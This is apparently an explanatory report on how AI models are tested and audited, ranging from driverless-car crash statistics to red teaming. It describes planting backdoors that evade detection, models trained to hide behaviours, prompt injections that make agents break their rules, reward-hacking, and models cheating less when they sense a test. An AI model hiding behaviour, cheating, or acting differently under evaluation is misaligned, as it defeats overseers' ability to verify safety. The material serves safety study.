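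The test can't give a general success rate because it involved only one team and ten models, counting an easier practice round. For a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, in 56 versions of a language model and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

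| Tool added to ordinary chat | Searches that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, from varied generated openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, from varied generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing replies with varied generated openings | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal workings. Tools that use this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders helped in a few cases. For a model biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, though two of the prompting tools reached 15. In another case, they revealed features related to the format of programming problems,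 but the agent failed to work out that the model was cheating on coding tests.

Planted flaws may be poor stand-ins for accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that a short burst of extra training leaves clear traces, which would make their models easier to investigate. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to investigate than ones that learn to sandbag by accident, because people designed theirs to avoid detection.

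A newer method uses those traces without searching for prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a small number of parameters on a fixed set of ordinary examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if nobody knows its trigger. The experiments were in controlled settings, and researchers have yet to compare the method with others.

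### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, better tools can't find every backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, but can get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested.

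One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that changes the model's decision when the last digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. No efficient test that only runs the model can therefore detect the change, but someone who reads the parameters might notice the added component.

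A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the model's parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through many randomly chosen wave-shaped functions and trains only the weight given to each. The company follows the method exactly on the correct data but chooses the random numbers so that they conceal a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction changes the model's answer. Telling the altered model from an unaltered one would mean solving a problem about as hard as those behind lattice-based encryption.

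The proof assumes that the trainer is dishonest, that the inspector has realistic computing power, and that these problems really are hard. It covers random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, a simple network with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer could do the same with other popular training methods while following them faithfully. Their result also doesn't apply to accidental flaws, such as a shortcut learned from hospital data, which may be hard to find but are not hidden by cryptography.

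Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who poisons training data can't achieve this kind of secrecy if they can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training teaches the model to recognise the trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. However, the defender must already have inputs known to set off the backdoor, and obtaining them may be the hardest part.

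Some defences don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them, although producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training. It could also add random noise to each application to mask small changes. Adding noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless.

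### Can interpretability support a safety claim?

Supporters say testing alone isn't enough. Barez and colleagues argue that tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, and that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's explanations showed signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test in 16% of transcripts from one safety evaluation, although Claude never said so, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The explanations don't establish whether Claude believed it was being tested or was responding to artificial-looking prompts, as Šekrst and Geld point out, but either would be a reason to distrust the test results.

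Probes, a simpler tool, have produced the most impressive detection figure. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for language models with a planted backdoor, and the probes predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUC above 0.99. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

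Nanda is nevertheless among the best-known doubters. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he does not expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. He wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. His team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) he argues for choosing methods by how well they perform on measurable safety-related tasks.

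The results of blind tests so far favour the doubters. Probes that worked on one planted backdoor raised false alarms over double negatives in another test, and access to a model's internal workings often helped less than better prompts. Supporters can reply that the tools are improving quickly and have already led developers to faulty training data, which is a good reason to use them to look for flaws. But before treating a search that finds nothing as evidence of safety, a developer would also need to know how often such searches miss flaws. In *AuditBench*, which grouped models by how the researchers had trained them, the average failure rate was about 49% for the easiest group and 78% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group a commercial model would resemble.

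## How much testing would show that a model is reliable?

Examining a model's internals can reveal flaws but can't yet show that none remain. Developers therefore rely mostly on running the model many times and counting its failures. The rarer the failures must be, the more runs they need, and for the worst failures the number is often too large to be practical.

### What a test without failures shows

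Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester tries it on n of those inputs, chosen independently. The probability that it handles all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A model with a failure rate of 3/n or more would therefore have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. Statisticians summarise a clean test like this:

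p < 3/n, with 95% confidence

The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on how reliable the model was likely to be before the test, so a 95% confidence bound of 3/n doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

In a pilot, Utah is letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. If the first 500 contain none, it is below 0.6%, which could still mean 600 wrong prescriptions among 100,000 patients.

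An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable here, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Ruling out a dangerous error that affects one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. The 0.6% bound also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, the bound from 500 apparently clean cases rises to 0.75%.

### How far a car must drive

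Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

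The table gives the miles needed to support three claims, all at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
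| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about 40 times as many miles as the death-free test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. The death-free test is shorter because it allows no deaths, but most fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail it for the same reason. A fleet that was 20% safer would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 9% chance of passing. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 55% chance.

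A fairer test has to allow some deaths and show that the fleet causes fewer than human drivers would. Chance makes this difficult, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. That gap of 25 is two and a half times the typical variation, enough to detect reliably. Over 275 million miles, the expected gap is 0.6 deaths, too small to distinguish from chance.

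Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect. The number of miles needed is proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the fraction by which the fleet is better. Detecting a 5% improvement therefore takes 19 times as many miles as detecting a 20% improvement. That is 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

### One failure in a billion hours

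Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. For the most critical functions, they aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system and 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that testing could not establish a failure rate this low for software.

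They also considered whether combining separately written programs would reduce the testing needed. If three programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion runs. But programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that failures are independent to that degree would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. The same objection applies to three networks trained on the same images, since the same rare situation may be missing from the training of all three.

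Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about a program's failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, and then sees it run for T hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours is

T / (T + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running 1,000 more without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running a million more. To justify more confidence, the assessor needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. Engineers can supply some of that evidence for a program they can read, but much less for a learned model, because it is opaque.

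### Minor crashes and larger fleets

A developer can shorten the test by counting events that are more frequent than deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in US traffic, so a developer can measure an injury rate in a few million miles and, if it is lower than the rate for human drivers, infer that the death rate is lower too. This works if the ratio of injuries to deaths stays about the same, but a computer may crash in different ways from a person. A fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would cause just as many deaths if each of its injuries were five times as likely to be fatal.

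The ratio might change if robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, a possibility that Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, raises in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). However, the cars mostly keep to speed limits, which should make their crashes milder. Minor crashes are therefore useful evidence about deaths, but an assessor has to check the link between them.

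Some frequent events are poor evidence even of minor harm. Companies testing cars with a safety driver often count disengagements, which are the times the driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a falling disengagement rate as proof of safety. A driver who comes to trust the car may take over less often even when it is necessary, and a company judged by this number has a reason to discourage takeovers.

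Larger fleets have reduced part of the problem RAND described. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers. By March 2026 Waymo was driving over four million miles a week. At that pace a fleet covers 275 million miles in 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

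These miles come from cars that already carry the public, so other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. A company can limit that risk by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a small fleet and enlarges it as failure-free driving builds confidence.

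### Counting evidence from before the test

The 3/n rule leaves out everything a developer learned before test driving began. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating them with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

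Zhao and colleagues, who include the same Strigini, use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the probability θ that the car meets an engineering target ε, a very low death rate. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. If the test is free of deaths, the worst case is a car that either just meets the target or is just worse than p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles, the odds that the car is good are

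θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

The target of 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand starts with odds of 9 to 1, so the odds must roughly double, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure, and one who starts at 95% needs no test miles.

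So the saving comes from the prior, which is bold in this example. It requires 90% confidence, before any road test, that the car will kill people at a hundredth of the human rate. Someone who was 90% confident only that the car would halve the death rate would need 137 million miles of testing.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system, built without machine learning, that stops the car safely. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. The backup would justify a strong prior only if it detects the hazards that the learned part misses, which may be the hardest thing to show.

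Simulation is another possible source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it can't cover crashes that only a computer would cause. In San Francisco in 2023, for example, a human driver hit a woman, who landed under a driverless Cruise car. The car then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

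Test records also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that decides when a car should brake. If its log records failures but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake, an assessor might try to be careful by assuming the worse kind. Salako and Muhammad found that such attempts at caution can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

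### What Waymo's record establishes

The most evidence for any driverless car comes from Waymo, which compares its own crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
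| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are far too large to be chance. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 180. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The larger reduction for serious injuries suggests that the cars' crashes are milder than people's, which supports using injuries to infer deaths. But the serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes, and it leaves out any case for which Waymo couldn't obtain the police report.

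Waymo chose the methods and supplied the mileage, so an outside check is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such check, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The researchers read reports of each crash up to the end of 2024 and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The researchers still had to use Waymo's mileage figures, because no US rule requires companies to publish them.

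Injuries fell partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside. Empty cars don't explain the 68% reduction, which includes crashes without injuries. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, also supports the view that the cars seldom cause serious crashes. Of 78 recent Waymo crashes with an injury or an open airbag, 48 happened when another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The crash descriptions came from Waymo's own reports to the regulator.

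The evidence shows very little about deaths, and Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles for a statistical conclusion. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record over that distance would fall just short of the RAND threshold of 275 million miles. Waymo's record isn't perfect, since its cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, according to Zipper, although they were not directly responsible for either. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the path of another car.

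Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divides those miles by the deaths and gets one death per 64 million miles, worse than the US average of one per 80 million. But the two figures count crashes differently. The US average uses the miles of every vehicle, so a fatal crash between two cars counts once against the mileage of both. Waymo's figure counts any fatal crash involving one of its cars against that car's mileage alone. Teoh and colleagues count each driver's involvement separately, which allows a closer comparison. In their data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which makes Waymo's record look slightly better.

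Neither comparison is very reliable with only two crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so the true rate could be much higher or much lower than the human rate. The count also depends on which crashes are included. CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) that a car in Dallas struck a man in August and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A rule that counts every fatal crash includes his death, but a rule based on fault might not. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison of deaths will require about two billion miles, which would take another eight years at four million miles a week.

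### When the calculation breaks down

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, that the test inputs are like those the model will receive in use, and that the model doesn't change. Real tests often violate all three assumptions.

Correlated test results provide less evidence of reliability than the same number of independent results. Suppose a developer tests a language model on 1,000 questions, made by filling 50 templates with 20 different names each. If the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 questions then count as about 95 independent ones. If the model makes no errors on the test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

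One unusual event can cause hundreds of failures at once in a fleet of self-driving cars, because every car runs the same software. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at the same time and blocked major junctions. Human drivers would have reacted in many different ways. A long record without such an event therefore shows little about how the fleet will handle one.

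The 3/n bound also applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose teenagers make up 2% of the first 500 patients in a prescription trial and 20% of patients later. The trial would include about ten teenagers, and if the model made no errors on them, that would show only that its error rate for teenagers is below 26%. The Waymo statistics cover ordinary streets in cities without much snow and exclude freeways, where the company's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes in 2026. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accordingly concludes only that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

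The people who support a model are part of the test conditions too. Remote staff can help Waymo's cars in confusing situations, so the cars' record reflects the cars and the staff together. That record might worsen if the fleet grew faster than the staff. Some language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the test itself can change the result.

Retraining is the most awkward problem because it changes the model that the developer tested. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It replies that researchers have long pooled different versions of safety equipment, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that each release goes through its own tests before use.

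Whether to count miles from older versions matters much more for deaths than for injuries. If Waymo made a major update every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars, at their present rate, about 12, so one month would be enough to confirm a large reduction in injuries. But 17 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 16 times the human rate, so a claim about deaths has to rely on miles from older versions.

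Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that takes a middle course between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Some confidence carries over from the old version, provided the assessor has reason to believe that the change was an improvement. For a learned model, that belief needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an unchanged backup system might keep the whole car's reliability roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network makes different mistakes for the backup to catch.

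Repeated testing can also make an unreliable model look reliable. A developer whose model fails a test will normally retrain it and try again. If every new version is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51%. That pass looks like strong evidence unless the developer also reports the other attempts.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

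A language model may answer millions of requests a day, so even very rare failures will happen. If a developer tests 1,000 requests and sees no harmful answer, then by the 3/n rule the model could still give as many as 30,000 harmful answers in ten million. Language models have one advantage over cars in testing, because they calculate a probability for each possible next token, which lets a researcher see how likely a bad output was even when the model didn't produce it.

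Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used this information to estimate how often small models would pick a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens that the models picked for between about one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running the models on more than four billion random inputs, but gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. If the true rate is one in ten million, ordinary sampling with that many runs has less than a 1% chance of seeing the output even once.

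One approach, importance sampling, deliberately searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for the search. If the search makes a certain input 1,000 times as common as it would be in normal use, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. In symbols, with p(x) for an input's normal probability, q(x) for its probability in the search, and N for the number of runs:

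estimated rate = (1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate without needing to find a failing input. It fits a statistical distribution to the scores inside the model on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often the rare token's score would be the highest.

Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Both can still be badly wrong. If the search never finds one kind of failing input, such as those with a backdoor trigger, importance sampling gives an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error. Extrapolation depends on rare inputs following the same pattern as common ones. The experiments used models with at most four layers and covered only single-token outputs, whereas most harmful behaviour takes a whole answer or a series of actions.

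Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in a certain harmful way, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. Most probabilities were tiny, but the highest one rose in a regular way as they tested more requests. They fitted a line to the highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

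The method made useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested. Its predictions for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Even with a tenfold error, a developer can judge whether to expect a harmful answer on the first day of use or after several years. The forecast applies only to requests of the same kind as those tested, and users who are trying to obtain a harmful answer will send different ones. A developer also has to name the harmful behaviour before measuring its probability.

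## Which tests find failures that an ordinary test set misses?

An ordinary test set has labels, so a program can mark the model's answers. But its inputs usually come from the same pool as the training data and leave out the same situations. Ashmore and colleagues note that developers can also add test inputs chosen for a particular purpose. Such inputs are easy to make. For example, a program can add fog to 50,000 road images in minutes. But it is hard to know the right output for each input, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem.

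### Checking how two outputs relate

Metamorphic testing avoids the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output, by comparing a model's outputs with each other. A tester may not know the ideal steering angle for a photograph of a road, but does know that light rain should hardly change it. The tester adds artificial rain to the photograph, runs the network on both versions and records a violation if the two angles differ too much.

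Tian, Pei and colleagues did this in *DeepTest* (2018) with three networks that had done well in a public competition to predict a driver's steering from camera images. They added rain, fog and blur, changed the brightness, and shifted or rotated the pictures. Small differences in steering are harmless, so they accepted the angle for an altered image if

(driver's angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × (average squared error on the original images)

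The tester chooses the tolerance λ. If the network's typical error is 2 degrees and λ is 5, the test allows an error of up to √(5 × 2²), or about 4.5 degrees, on an altered image. A larger λ results in fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

DeepTest found thousands of violations, many of them large enough to cause a crash if a car had steered that way. The networks were tested on recorded images and were not controlling a car. A car that steered wrongly for one image might have corrected itself at the next.

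A tester can reword a question to a language model and check that the answer stays the same. The tool LLMORPH includes 36 relations of this kind. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, of which 18% on average found a violation. These models are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

Many violations were false alarms. In *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), people checked 937 of them and found about 62% to be real. If that share holds for the rest, the real failure rate was about 11%. Some false alarms occurred because the rewording changed the meaning of the question, and others because the program misjudged whether two answers meant the same thing. Repeating a test doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), 21% of the real violations recurred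 in all ten runs, and so did 23% of the false ones.

Metamorphic testing also can't find an error that affects both outputs equally. A detector that misses a wheelchair user in both dry weather and rain passes the test, so developers still need some labelled examples of the situations they care about.

### Measuring what the tests have covered

A developer who can generate unlimited tests needs to know when to stop. Branch coverage doesn't help, because processing almost any image runs nearly all of a network's code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In each network the researchers studied, processing ten random images ran all the code but never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

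DeepXplore altered images to simultaneously activate more neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so this method also avoids the oracle problem. It found thousands of errors, but it was unclear how much neuron coverage had contributed, since the method also searched for disagreements.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for it to existing methods of finding errors. The resulting tests covered more neurons but found fewer errors, and the images looked less natural. One likely reason is superposition, which can make one neuron respond to unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both wheelchairs and cones, a picture of a cone is enough to cover it, even if no test includes a wheelchair. Neuron coverage also ignores which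 neurons are active together, so two images could activate every neuron between them while leaving almost every combination untested.

Engineers of driverless cars now focus more on covering real-world conditions in their tests. Foretellix, a company that makes testing software, argued for this approach in 2016. A program generates scenarios within set limits, checks the results and records which conditions it has tested. Engineers don't need to understand the network's inner workings to use this record, because it describes only the inputs.

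The carmaker has 240 combinations of light, weather, distance and viewing angle in which someone might crawl across a road. With 20 well-chosen tests, it can try every pair of conditions, such as fog at night or rain at 60 metres. These tests would catch any fault that appears whenever two particular conditions occur together. They could miss a fault that appears only when night, fog and a side view occur together.

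The list of conditions should come from the operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For SMIRK this was a rural road in clear daylight, which is narrow enough to cover thoroughly. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that general-purpose models have no stated domain, and that their many possible uses make their risks intractable to assess. Even with a stated domain, coverage depends on which conditions its writers thought to list.

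### Searching for small changes that fool a network

Testers can also search directly for failures. If they have a network's parameters, they can use the same calculus as in training, but hold the parameters fixed and change the image. The simplest version, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, makes one change:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

Here x is the image, ∇ₓℓ measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed. The method changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger versions take many smaller steps, recalculating the directions each time and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. If the network's answer changes but a person would still see the same thing, the result is an adversarial example.

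Tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of an image's 360,960 pixel values by a weight of 0.00001 or −0.00001 and adds up the results. The image scores 3, which means a 95% probability that it shows a pedestrian. Moving every pixel by two shades in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 360,960 × 2 × 0.00001, or about 7.2, and the probability falls to about 1.5%. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.012.

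The same arithmetic explains why ordinary tests miss adversarial examples and why they are unlikely to occur by chance on the road. They matter most when someone might cause them deliberately. An attacker can't usually edit the pixels inside a car's camera, but researchers have made a classifier misread a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign. If a search finds no adversarial examples, a stronger search might still find one. Only a proof can rule them out within a given ε.

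### Searching a simulator for likely crashes

For a whole car, a tester usually wants to find a plausible series of events that ends in a crash. Random simulation is slow at this for the same reason as road testing, since crashes are rare. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, learns from each simulated run where to look next. Applied to a car approaching a pedestrian, it could work like this:

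1. The simulator places the car 40 metres from a crossing as a pedestrian steps out.
2. The search program picks an error for the car's next measurement of the pedestrian's position, such as half a metre to the left. It adds the logarithm of that error's probability to the run's score, so unlikely errors cost more.
3. The car's software receives the faulty measurement and brakes or steers. The simulator then moves everything forward by a tenth of a second.
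4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the car hits the pedestrian or the time runs out. If there was no collision, it subtracts a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the car missed.
5. The program starts a new run, favouring errors that led to high scores but sometimes trying others. After thousands of runs, it reports the collision with the highest score.

The penalty guides the search towards near misses and then collisions. Among collisions, the most likely ones score highest. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and two series of five measurements both cause a crash. One has a single error of 2.5 metres, and the other has five errors of 0.75 metres. The second series is about 970 times as likely, so engineers should deal with it first.

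The program doesn't need access to the internals of the car's software, so it works on opaque networks. But the ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. This example treats successive errors as independent. Because a real detector's errors aren't independent, the true probability of five errors in a row may be much higher than the simulator's figure.

The simulator may also be wrong about whether the car would crash. Fremont and colleagues checked this in 2020 by repeating simulated pedestrian scenarios with a real car and a dummy on a test track. Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% were unsafe, compared with about 7% of those based on safe ones. The trial was small, but it suggests that simulation works well for choosing track tests but not for replacing them. If engineers choose track tests only from simulated failures, the simulator and the track tests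 will both miss failures caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as glare on a wet road.

### Red teaming language models

Testers look for failures in language models by red teaming, which means acting as someone who wants the model to misbehave. In a competition that Zou and colleagues described in 2025, people attacked 22 AI agents, often by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent would read (prompt injection). More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts caused an agent to break its rules.

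That is a success rate of about 3%, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Zou and colleagues found that most agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

Finding a failure in a well-defended model can take far longer. In August 2024 Anthropic invited people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get its model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of its defences and found none. In early 2025, 339 people tried to break a later version, which refused fewer harmless requests, in a public trial. They spent about 3,700 hours between them, and one succeeded. Even the earlier result, 3,000 hours without a success, is compatible with one success every 1,000 hours by the 3/n rule.

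Models can do the same work more cheaply. Hagendorff and colleagues (2025) told four reasoning models to talk nine other models into answering 70 harmful requests. For 97% of the requests, at least one attacker got a fully harmful answer from at least one target. But the targets differed greatly, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to only about 3% of the requests.

Some defences have since improved. According to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, the success rate of prompt injection fell from about 20% to near zero in April 2026. Anthropic reports that the model's successor, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These results are encouraging, but benchmarks often don't adapt to a defence the way attackers do. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences, most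 of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When they designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### When a model recognises a test

Red teaming and most other tests of language models assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise the test, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family of closed models did best.

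A model may also raise the possibility that it is being tested without being asked about it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often the thought changed what it did.

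Counting how often a model says it is being tested can also miss awareness that it doesn't put into words. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned them in 11% of interactions.

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, but *Eval Awareness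 is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a similar effect from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when a model's awareness of the test was removed, and less common when awareness was added.

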